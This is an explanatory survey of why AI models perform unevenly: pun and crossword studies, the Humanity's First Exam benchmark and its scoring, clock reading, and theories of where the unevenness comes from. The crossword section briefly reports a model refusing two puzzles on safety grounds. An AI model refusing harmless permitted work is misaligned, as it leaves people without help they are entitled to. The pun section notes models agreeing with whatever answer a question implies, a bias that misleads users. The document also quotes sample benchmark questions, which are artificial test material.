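In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) replaced the characters in well-known idioms with others that have the same pronunciation. The result is nonsense on paper but sounds like the idiom when read aloud. GPT-4o identified the idiom in 61.8% of cases, while people were right almost every time.

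GPT-4o had the necessary knowledge. It could write the pronunciation of the nonsense characters in 99.6% of cases and name the idiom from a written pronunciation in 94.6%. If errors in the two steps are independent, GPT-4o would succeed about 94% of the time by doing one after the other (0.996 × 0.946). DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 97.7% on the original task. GPT-4o therefore failed mainly because it did not apply its knowledge of pronunciation.

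In real Chinese puns, GPT-4o found the punning word in 97.6% of cases but the similar-sounding word in only 71.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.0% and 81.3%. Small models sometimes don't even suggest a word that sounds similar. *PunGraph* (2026) notes this of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5.

Models still miss puns when they can hear them. Su and colleagues tested models on spoken English puns, most of them read by a synthetic voice. The audio version of GPT-4o found the missing word for 85.2% of puns on identical sounds but only 59.1% of puns on similar sounds. GPT-4o scored higher, at 98.4% and 67.0%, when it worked from another program's transcript of the recording.

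### Whether models just agree that there is a joke

Trouble with sound can explain why a model fails to connect "peace" with "piece", but not why it labels a sentence a pun when it isn't one. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models tend to give the answer a question seems to imply. The question "Is this a pun?" may imply that the answer is yes.

In *I See What You Did There*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by also asking whether an example was *not* a pun. Each example combines a picture with a caption. One shows two pears holding hands with the caption "We make a great pear", a pun on "pair". In a version without the pun, the fruits are apples. The table shows the results for puns on sound and their altered versions.

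| Model | Puns recognised, usual question | Puns recognised, opposite question | Non-puns rejected, usual question | Non-puns rejected, opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 | 96.9% | 4.6% | 2.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3% | 90.7% | 37.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9% | 96.4% | 26.8% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 96.9% | 13.4% | 26.8% |

LLaVA, an older open model, almost always gave the answer the question suggested. The three newer models gave nearly the same answers about real puns however the question was worded. But when the question suggested that there was no pun, they still reported a pun in 42% to 73% of the examples that had none. Agreeing with the question therefore explains only part of their mistakes.

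The same study provides evidence against sound as the cause. All three newer models were even worse at rejecting altered versions of puns that use two meanings of a single spelling and so don't depend on similar sounds. With the usual question, GPT-5.1 rejected 24.3% of these altered versions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected only 10.2%.

### Whether models recall familiar jokes

The remaining explanation is that models respond to the familiar form of a joke, or have memorized the original. This fits the results on PunBreak, where GPT-4o rejected 99% of random sentences but fewer than half of the altered puns. It also fits the low precision on PunnyPattern, where several models labeled many ordinary sentences beginning "I used to be" or "Old ... never die" as puns.

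One of DeepSeek-R1's errors looks like recall of the original joke. The altered sentence is about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than "his octet", an octet being a group of eight bits. The model explained "octet" as a pun on "bite", which makes sense only if the word is "byte", as it presumably was in the original. The model may not have remembered this particular joke, though, because the saying "his bark is worse than his bite" would have been enough to suggest the missing word.

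A better experiment would use newly written puns that no model could have learned. Researchers would alter half of them, ask both the usual and the opposite question, and provide the pronunciation of every word in some of the runs. If false explanations were much rarer than with well-known puns, recall would be the main cause. If they depended on the wording of the question, the main cause would be the models' tendency to agree with it. If providing pronunciations prevented them, the main cause would be trouble using sound. None of these studies combines all three comparisons.

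Outside puns and English, models also find humour where there is none. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) had models rate answers in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny replies to a prompt. The models gave high scores even to answers that had nothing to do with the prompt.

### Cryptic crosswords

In British cryptic crosswords, a clue normally contains a definition of the answer and a set of hidden instructions for building the same word. Chatterjee (2026), in *Darmok*, gives the example "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". The definition is "capital". The rest works as follows:

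- "Note" is MI, from the musical scale do, re, mi.
- "Aluminium" is AL, its chemical symbol.
- "Invested in" means that MI goes inside AL, which gives AMIL.
- "Raised" means that the letters run upwards, because this answer is written downwards in the grid.

The answer is LIMA, the capital of Peru.

Darmok, a system that combines several language models, took part in the *Times* Crossword Championship in London on 10 October 2026, outside the official standings. It solved all 210 clues across seven puzzles without an error. It finished the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion needed 10 minutes 5 seconds.

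Chatterjee then gave the same puzzles to four models on their own, three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all 21, in a median time of about four and a half minutes. Claude Fable 5 solved 19, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 and Gemini 4 Argon 15. The failures had almost nothing to do with wordplay. Fable refused two puzzles on safety grounds, Sol mostly ran out of time, and Gemini got stuck in repetitive checking. The models got 2,159 of 2,160 clues right in the 72 grids they returned.

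They could not have learned these answers from earlier puzzles. The crossing words don't supply every letter either, since 40% to 50% of the letters in each word of a standard *Times* grid belong to no other word. Sometimes only the wordplay can determine a letter. PAUPERISE and PAUPERIZE mean the same thing, so if no other word crosses the eighth letter, the solver has to use the wordplay to choose between S and Z.

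This is strong evidence that the models of autumn 2026 can handle double meanings and complicated wordplay. But the score depends only on the letters in the grid, so a model can sometimes get credit by guessing an answer from the definition without understanding the rest of the clue. A bigger problem is that the score doesn't penalize a model for seeing wordplay in every sentence. Testing for that would require adding clues whose instructions don't produce an answer and asking the model to identify them. PunBreak does this for puns, but its published results are for models from 2024 and early 2025.

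### Checking an explanation

Asking a model for an explanation makes a false one less likely. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 identify the words and meanings instead of only answering yes or no, it rejected 91.0% of the altered sound puns, up from 37.9%. But it recognised only 79.4% of the real ones, down from 93.3%.

A reader can check the result with questions much like those Zangari and Marcuzzo gave their annotators:

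1. **Is the word in the text?** Some models in Xu and colleagues' test discussed a "fan" when the caption said "lamp".
2. **Does the word have both meanings?** A dictionary can settle this. "Enthusiasm" fails because it never means money.
3. **If the pun depends on sound, do the two words sound alike?** Saying them aloud is usually enough. One model claimed that "banana" sounds like "soul".
4. **What else in the sentence supports each meaning?** "Banker" supports the financial meaning of "interest", but nothing in the sentence about fairy tales supports "wizen".

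It also helps to replace the punning word with a synonym and ask about the new sentence in a separate conversation. If the model still finds a pun, its explanation of the original is weak evidence that it understood the joke, even if the explanation is correct.

Having the model do these checks itself is less reliable. Xu and colleagues prompted models to check the picture, quote the exact word and verify the link between the two meanings. This raised the share of altered sound puns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected from 35.3% to only 49.5%.

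## Answering elementary questions correctly every time

The leading models of late 2026 usually answer correctly when asked something almost anyone could answer, such as how many coffee mugs are in a picture. On Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of elementary questions, the five best models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time, while the people who tried the questions averaged 90.8%. The models' remaining errors are clustered. The best model seems to have made all of its errors in about a tenth of the question groups.

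### Small tasks inside automated work

A company might use a model to count the boxes in a delivery photo, read the time from a picture of a clock, or answer customers without mentioning a product that isn't out yet. Each of these is easy for a person. An automated process may have no one checking the results, so even a rare error can go through.

These tasks involve more steps than they seem to. To count objects, a model has to find each one exactly once and decide whether it qualifies. In the mug question, a mug counts only if it is in the front of the picture and has no steam rising from it.

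Another question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The correct answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. If a model had a 99% chance of naming each colour correctly, independently of the others, it would get all five right only about 95% of the time.

A negative instruction, such as "summarise this complaint without naming the customer", is hard because the model has to avoid the wording it would normally produce. Most summaries of a complaint begin with the customer's name.

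To apply a rule to symbols, a model must follow the rule exactly and ignore what usually goes together. For example, swapping A and B in ABBA gives BAAB. A model that first turns every A into B gets BBBB, and when it then turns every B into A, it gets AAAA.

### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which people showed new models failing at something easy. They expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts and used it to define 23 narrow skills. Then they wrote new questions for each skill, so that no model could have seen them before. Each of these seed questions had to meet three requirements:

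- It tests a single skill, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- At least one of five models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers ran this check in May and June 2026 with GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and two versions of Gemini 3.1 (Pro and Flash-Lite).
- It is easy to explain, people can solve it without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it looks absurd.

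This produced 321 seeds. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, covering 20 of the skills. Each family consists of a seed and three variations, which according to Faisal change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic.

Seventy-nine of the families include pictures, and the other 57 are text only. Thirteen families test negative or formatting instructions, eight test rules for symbols, and only three test basic arithmetic. DeepMind published 112 of the prompts and keeps the other 432 private so that companies cannot train their models on them.

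### Sixteen right answers out of sixteen

The exam's main score, family pass^4, is based on pass^4, the share of tasks a model solves on all four attempts. Family pass^4 scores whole families of questions instead of single questions. Faisal explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

Each model actually answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues build their measure on earlier work on pass^k, so they presumably use the usual estimate, which is C(c, 4) / 15 for a prompt with c right answers out of six. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score:

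| Right answers on the four prompts, out of six each | Family score |
|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |
| 6, 6, 6, 5 | 0.33 |
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0.11 |
| 6, 6, 6, 4 | 0.07 |
| 6, 6, 6, 3 | 0 |

This is a severe measure. A single wrong answer out of 24 costs the family two-thirds of its score.

DeepMind tested 18 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% of its individual answers correct and a family pass^4 score of 92.4%. The top five models averaged 85.8% on the family score. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

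Astra answered a single question incorrectly about one time in 45, and it failed about one in thirteen whole families of questions. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, mistakenly gives the family figure as the share of easy questions that the best model gets wrong.

Small differences between the leading models may also be due to chance. With only 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of up to about 4.5 percentage points. That is enough to make the order of two models a few points apart uncertain, but not to explain the 12-point gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon.

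### Whether rare errors explain the gap

A family counts as correct only if all 16 answers are right. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.97^16, or about 61%. The top five models averaged 85.8%, far better than they would have done if their errors had been scattered evenly.

They can only have done so if their errors fell mostly on the same questions. Astra answered 544 prompts six times each, and about 72 of its 3,264 answers were wrong. The table shows the family score for four ways of distributing 72 errors.

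| Where the 72 errors fall | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|
| At random over all prompts | 70% |
| On 12 prompts that Astra always gets wrong, in ten families | 93% |
| On 24 prompts that it gets wrong half the time, in ten families | 93% |
| On every prompt in three families, always wrong | 98% |

Astra's score of 92.4% is far from what random errors would have produced. The missing 7.6% equals the full score of about ten of the 136 families. Since a single error removes two-thirds of a family's score, at most 15 families can contain errors, while random errors would have affected about 56.

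DeepMind also reports family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. All of the top five scored 100% on it, so Astra cannot have failed three whole families every time either.

That leaves the two patterns in the middle of the table, or a mixture of them. In the first, the model always fails on questions with particular details, although it can answer close variants. In the second, it answers a whole type of question inconsistently. If family pass@4 requires at least one right answer to each of the four prompts, Astra's 100% means that there was no prompt it always got wrong, which leaves only the second pattern.

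The gap between the scores for single answers and whole families is therefore evidence of specific weaknesses. A family score near 70% would have suggested chance errors.

A user can remove most random errors by asking three times and taking the majority answer. At an error rate of 3%, at least two of three independent answers are wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If the model gets a question wrong half the time, a majority vote can be wrong as often as a single answer, but the three answers will often disagree, which at least warns the user. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, repeating the question doesn't help.

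### Questions selected because models failed them

The exam's error rates are a poor estimate of how often models fail on easy questions in general, because DeepMind kept only seeds that at least one model had already failed.

Suppose every model has a 0.1% chance of error on 90% of a set of easy questions and a 10% chance on the rest. The average error rate is then 1.1%. During selection, five models answer each question four times, and a question is kept if any of the 20 answers is wrong. This rule keeps 88% of the harder questions (1 − 0.9^20) but only 2% of the others. The average error rate on the kept questions is 8.3%, more than seven times as high, although the models are no worse.

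These numbers are invented, and the true effect on the exam could be larger or smaller. Requiring failures to look absurd adds to the effect, because it excludes dull questions that models often get wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge that the new exam's name alludes to, used a stricter filter. It excluded every question that a leading AI model could answer at the time, so the first scores were much lower than on other tests (University of Sydney, 2026).

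The choice of models for the filter may also affect the ranking. Two of the five came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, the exam is harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This may have slightly helped OpenAI's models, which took the first two places, but it is unlikely to explain all of Astra's large lead over Claude Fable 5.2.

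Selection matters less when comparing single attempts with repeated ones, because both scores use the same questions. The individual failures are also real however DeepMind found them, and they are a problem for any company whose work depends on one of these tasks.

DeepMind is running a Kaggle competition until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 in prizes, for everyday questions that current models get wrong. It plans to use the results in later editions, so the next version may be even harder. A lower score on a future edition would therefore not show that models had become less reliable.

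### How reliable people are on the same questions

At least three of the four human raters answered each seed in the final exam correctly. If their average of 90.8% covers these same seeds, about 37% of the seeds must have received one wrong answer. People find the questions easy but still make mistakes, perhaps because they look too quickly or misread the wording.

On a single attempt, the top five models were more accurate than people, even though the selection favoured people. A seed question was included only if a model had failed it, and kept only if most of the human raters agreed. The comparison isn't exact, because the raters' result covers only the seed questions, while the models' results include the variations.

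The exam has no published human score for whole families. If people's errors were spread evenly, they would get all 16 answers right only about 21% of the time (0.908^16). Their errors are surely concentrated too, so the real figure would be higher. But nothing in the exam shows that people would beat Astra's 92.4%.

The exam is better evidence that models fail in unexpected places than that they are less reliable than people overall. A person who miscounts six mugs will probably also miscount sixty, so a supervisor can plan for it. But a supervisor who has just seen a model solve a research problem has no similar reason to expect it to miscount six mugs.

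### Where more reasoning time helps

Most leading models can spend more or less time on written reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved results on text and symbols far more than on visual perception. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) repeats the news site The Decoder's statement that more computing time doesn't solve the problem, which is fair for pictures but too broad for text.

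The letter swap shows why text is different. The prompt contains everything the model needs, and with time to reason, the model can write out A, B, B, A, put the replacement under each letter, check the result against the rule and go back to any step. The disguised Chinese idioms were similar, and a model that reasoned before answering did much better on them than GPT-4o.

When a question includes a picture, the model often makes its mistake before it starts reasoning. If it has missed a faint wisp of steam, it can go through the mugs one by one and still get the wrong number. More reasoning helps only if the model looks at the picture again and sees something different.

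Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%, according to Rojas. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, so models were about twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. If these shares cover all 18 models combined, they mostly describe the weaker models, which made most of the errors. Astra's few failures could be distributed differently.

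The models had no tools in this test. For the text questions, a tool would often work better than more reasoning. Two lines of code can swap letters without error, and a simple search can check whether a summary contains the customer's name. To check a count of mugs, a person or a separate vision program has to examine the picture again.

The amount of reasoning also affects the ranking. As Rojas points out, DeepMind tested each model at particular reasoning settings, and the order could change if the models' makers adjusted them. Someone who uses Astra at a lower setting to save money shouldn't expect 92.4%, at least on the text questions.

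### Reading a clock

Reading analogue clocks was one of the clearest known weaknesses of leading models in early 2026. The best model read them correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of AI.

Reading a clock face requires judging direction, which caused the largest group of errors on Humanity's First Exam. The minute hand moves 6° per minute. The hour hand moves 30° per hour, or half a degree per minute, so it points straight at a number only on the hour.

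At 2:50, the minute hand points at the 10 and the hour hand is at 85°, just short of the 3. A reader who takes the hour to be the number nearest the hour hand will say 3:50, and one who confuses the two hands will say about 10:14.

The second mistake can be caught because at 10:14 the hour hand would be 7° past the 10, and on this clock the hand near the 10 points straight at it. It is usually easier to tell the hands apart by length, but some clocks have hands of nearly equal length, or no numbers.

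Reasoning can help with the arithmetic of reading a clock. A model that has measured both angles correctly can work out the time and check that the hands agree. If it measures the hour hand at 95° instead of 85°, the check may reveal an error, but the model still has to measure the image more accurately to identify it.

The 50.1% figure predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models, so it doesn't measure how well the best models read clocks in December 2026. CAD scores rose steeply within months, and clock reading may have improved as quickly. Astra's 97.8% on single answers suggests it is unlikely to get half of easy visual tasks wrong in general, but that score is an average over 20 skills, and Astra could still be weak at one of them. Anyone who needs a model to read dials or gauges should test it on pictures of those instruments.

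## Why capability is uneven

Random slips would affect all easy tasks about equally. The errors of leading models cluster in particular kinds of task, so they need a more specific cause. Researchers have proposed four main ones:

- **Rare tasks:** the training data contain few examples of the task.
- **Automatic grading:** training improves a model most where a program can check the result.
- **Lost information:** the form in which a model receives text and pictures leaves out letters, sounds or positions.
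- **Familiar patterns:** the model treats a task as the well-known one it resembles.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same failure. Two other explanations place the cause outside the model, one in poor prompts and missing tools and the other in the habit of judging models by human standards.

### Rare tasks

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. Each prediction adjusts the model slightly, so a task that appears on millions of pages affects it far more than one that appears on ten. If this explains the unevenness, accuracy should depend on how common a task is in the training data rather than on how hard people find it.

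Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, shows the effect in a model trained from scratch on the 15 puzzle. The player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid, using the one empty square, until they are in order. Bhatia proceeded as follows:

1. He invented a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop for "solved".
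2. Each sentence in this language begins with 16 symbols that describe the starting board. It then lists the tile moved at each step and ends with the full stop.
3. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, which gave a million sentences.
4. A GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next symbol in these sentences.

Before training, the model's moves were random and mostly impossible. After training, it solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards, 2,996 of them with exactly the same moves as the algorithm. The puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

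Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to output the full stop. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included no such board. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board just before its last move, but only after a long list of other moves, so the model lacked practice with sentences that start from one.

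*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models for the same effect. The models were given 80 programming problems to solve in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange. A Whitespace program, for example, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The table shows the best result in each language with any of five prompting methods, and the number of public projects tagged with that language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

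| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Models score far lower in these five languages than in Python, but the languages are hard to use as well as rare, even for someone with the full documentation. Scores among the five also don't follow the number of projects in each language. Models did best in Befunge-98, which is rarer than Brainfuck and Whitespace.

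A fairer test would use a language that is unfamiliar but simple, and the programs with altered rules come closer to this. GPT-5-mini still solved most of the short programs when unknown symbols replaced the usual operators, which suggests that unfamiliarity does much less harm when the language is simple.

### Tasks that a program can grade

After learning from text, most leading models also go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, receives a reward for a good result, and becomes more likely to produce similar results. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that a model can practise a task this way if it can start again, make many attempts and have each one scored automatically. Writing code that has tests meets these conditions, but explaining a joke does not.

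In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy argues that training with an automatic checker makes models' abilities "spike" near tasks with checkable answers. If so, this training should improve performance on those tasks much more than on others.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this on several small models. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems, with rewards from a program that checked its final answers against the key. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with rewards from a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score whole responses without being given a correct answer.

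| Test | Before | Maths with answer checker | Chat with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder competition maths (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The conversation scores fit Karpathy's argument, because the copy with the answer checker fell far behind. The other scores fit it less well. Maths and programming improved almost as much without a checker, and practice in maths improved programming even though the maths problems included almost no programming. However, a short training run on a small model may not show what much longer training does to a leading one.

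Rewarding only the final answer could also leave models better at producing solutions than at judging them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) took correctly solved maths problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. The researchers removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

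Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2% of the flaws and GPT-5 only 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 detected the most, at 83.4%. The 195 people in the study solved 80.8% of their problems and detected 74.5% of the flaws, a much smaller gap.

Sun and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept a flawed solution if its final answer is correct. In four open models, they took damaged solutions that the model had accepted and replaced its internal activity at the answer with the activity that a wrong answer produces. The models then rejected between 52% and 86% of these solutions. The researchers suspect that training on final answers causes this leniency, but they didn't train any models to test the idea.

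The comparison with people is also weaker than it looks. People graded only the easier, school-level problems, and they did little better than chance at noticing a deleted step, so that flaw can't be trivial to spot. Some of the paper's verdicts are debatable. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a wordy solution about toy cars and trucks that the paper counts as circular. But the solution describes 20 as the number of trucks that, "when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", and a lenient teacher might accept that.

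### What tokens and image encoders leave out

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters, because software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. If "mugs" is a single token, its number doesn't show that the word has four letters or rhymes with "bugs". The model can learn such facts only from other text that mentions or implies them.

An image encoder typically divides a picture into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. If these lists do not preserve a detail such as faint steam, later reasoning cannot recover it. If this explanation is right, a hard question should become easy once the model gets the missing information in another form.

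For text, most of the evidence is against tokens as the cause. GPT-4o often failed to recognise disguised Chinese idioms even though it could write down the pronunciation of nearly all of them, so it had the information and didn't use it. Sharma and Chopra also ruled out tokens as the cause of the zero scores in Whitespace, a programming language made of invisible characters.

Image encoders may explain some of the uneven performance. On BenchCAD's numerical questions, models did much better when given a part's code than when given images of it. But the code states many of the dimensions outright, so this comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect.

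In *Frontier models are surprisingly bad at jigsaw puzzles*, August (2026) describes several hours of informal tests in July in which leading models did terribly. Solving a jigsaw requires matching shapes and positions and also keeping track of many pieces, so difficulty with either could explain the failures.

### When a network learns only part of what it needs

A network can also fail when it receives all the information and has plenty of training data. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) demonstrated this with an artificial task made of two layers, both known exactly.

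The network receives a series of boards. Each board has five slots and four weights, and sometimes several weights share a slot. The first part of the task is to add up the weight in each slot.

The second layer uses only the total in the first slot. Measured in twelfths, a total of up to 12 makes the board "low", 24 or more makes it "high", and anything between is "neutral". A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The network has to give the probability of each category for the next board:

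| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After a neutral board, the correct prediction depends on the most recent non-neutral board. The network therefore has to evaluate the current board and retain information about an earlier one.

Tsiokos trained three small networks on the predictions alone, without the slot totals. On average they were almost perfect. The gap between their predicted probabilities and the true ones was at most 0.0003 bits, far below the limit of 0.01 that Tsiokos had set in advance.

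The networks failed on histories that Tsiokos constructed from a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. He measured each error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The worst error in each network was about 0.25. The two rows of the table differ by exactly 0.25, (1/4 + 0 + 1/4) / 2, so the worst predictions were as wrong as if the network had the switch in the opposite position.

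Such errors barely affect the average because long neutral runs are rare. A neutral board comes up a quarter of the time, so the chance of eight in a row is (1/4)^8, or about one in 65,000.

This looks like another case of sparse training data, and networks also trained on long histories did make smaller errors, though other settings had changed too and may explain part of the improvement. But none of the nine networks trained this way passed all of Tsiokos's tests. He tested three of them on all 24,435 possible boards, and they misclassified 58, 328 and 87 boards. Nearly all of these boards had a total right next to one of the two cutoffs.

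Further experiments kept the training data the same and changed one thing at a time:

- **Connecting the layers.** Some networks had also learned to output the slot totals, but their predictions did not use that output. They misread between 331 and 725 boards. When Tsiokos fed the totals into the prediction during training, this fell to between 39 and 117.
- **Changing the format.** Networks that received the exact totals misread at most two boards if each possible total had its own input. If the same totals arrived as fractions, they misread between 10 and 317.
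- **Training further.** One network added correctly on all 1,555 test sequences. After a single training step aimed only at the prediction, between 5 and 518 were still correct, depending on the run. Smaller steps did much less damage.

The second result bears on tokens and image encoders. An awkward format can cause errors even if it loses nothing.

These networks have about 40,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading language model, and Tsiokos ran most conditions only three times. He leaves open whether large models fail for the same reasons.

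### Familiar patterns

A model that has learned to predict usual continuations may respond to a slightly unusual task as if it were the familiar version. This explanation overlaps with the one based on rarity but is more specific, because it predicts that the wrong answer should be the right answer to the familiar task.

Several of the failures with altered code and broken puns match this prediction. GPT-4 described an altered heap function as if it were the standard one. GPT-5-mini did worse when + and − swapped meanings than when unknown symbols replaced them. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, the unknown symbols should have been at least as hard as the swapped ones.

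*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews research that compares this with weak inhibitory control in people, meaning a poor ability to suppress a habitual response when the situation changes. Some researchers attribute the models' behavior to the training objective of predicting the next token. Others think that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input, is spread too thinly over complex tasks.

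In Scientific American's *You Can Probably Beat ChatGPT at These Math Brainteasers. Here's Why*, ChatGPT solves an old riddle about three switches and a light bulb. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama says that even correct logic from such a model proves only that its training data contained a lot of that logic.

Recombining patterns from training data plausibly explains how models respond to a famous riddle, but it can't explain everything they do. Bhatia's model solved thousands of boards it had never seen, and when Levent Alpöge and Claude found their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, there was no earlier proof to copy. If even these count as recombined patterns, no success could contradict the explanation, and it can't help predict which tasks models will fail.

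### Gaps in the tests and gaps in the models

Developers are unlikely to fix a weakness that their tests don't cover. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for looking for gaps in models and benchmarks at the same time.

Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of separate "concepts". Another program gives each concept a label, such as "Historical date and time period formatting". For every benchmark question, the method records how strongly each concept is active. The model's score for a concept is then an average of its marks, weighted by this activity:

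score = Σ (mark × activity) / Σ activity

Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 in one it gets right. Its score is (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and ten benchmarks. They found 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, that none of the benchmarks covered. Many concerned the assistant's own role, such as explaining why it needs more information. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts.

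The model scored well on concepts about programming and offering help. Its weakest concepts included politely refusing requests, periods of time, palindromes and the addition sign. The low scores for time and letters match weaknesses other researchers had found by hand.

Bohacek and colleagues suggest that gaps in benchmarks may cause gaps in models, because developers overlook what they don't measure. The overlap between the two sets of gaps is consistent with this, but it doesn't show which came first. The method doesn't correct for difficulty, so a concept may score low because it is active mostly in hard questions. It also can't find concepts that the model lacks entirely. The published results cover only small open models, so they are weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

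### Poor prompts, missing tools and low effort

Some failures disappear when the set-up changes, most clearly in the esoteric languages. In a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, six coding agents could edit files and run programs before they submitted an answer. The best agent scored 88 percentage points higher than the worst, so it must have scored at least 88%. In the first study, no model had scored above 11.2% in any of these languages.

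The strongest agents often avoided writing the strange language directly. Instead, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, then tested and corrected it. The tools removed the failure by turning a rare task into a common one, as one would expect if the failure came from scarce training data.

Prompts can matter almost as much. GPT-5.1 rejected far more false puns when it had to name the words and meanings than when it answered only yes or no. A failure on one short prompt may therefore be due to the prompt rather than a lack of ability.

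Other failures persist even when models get more guidance or do more reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave their models detailed instructions and six examples of graded solutions. The models produced more reasoning when grading the damaged solutions than when solving the problems, but they still accepted many of the flaws. Three worked examples raised scores in the esoteric languages by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

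Whether a test should allow tools depends on its purpose. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of Bhatia's puzzle, without letting them run code. The 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable arrangements, and a simple program can search them all. A company that lets its model run code can therefore ignore the result, but a researcher measuring how well a model keeps track of a changing board has to forbid code.

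Repeating a question helps distinguish a lasting weakness from low effort or bad luck. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) similarly divide reasoning models' errors into a systematic part and a part that varies by chance.

### Uneven by human standards

An unscrambled 15 puzzle looks easy to people because they understand the goal before they make a move, but for Bhatia's model it was among the most unusual boards possible. Karpathy draws a similar contrast when he calls language models "ghosts" rather than animals. Evolution shaped human brains for survival in a group, while training shapes models to imitate text and collect rewards, so there is little reason to expect them to have the same strengths.

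*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) makes a similar argument mathematically. Training can change a model only by a limited amount, and if that change is concentrated on some abilities, progress must be uneven. On this view, an even profile would be surprising. But the argument doesn't predict which everyday tasks will lag.

How uneven a model looks also depends on the people it is compared with. Morris and colleagues express each score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and their jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the average in competition maths and 1.02 below it in visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the average in both, by 2.29 and 0.47, and the index fell to 0.91.

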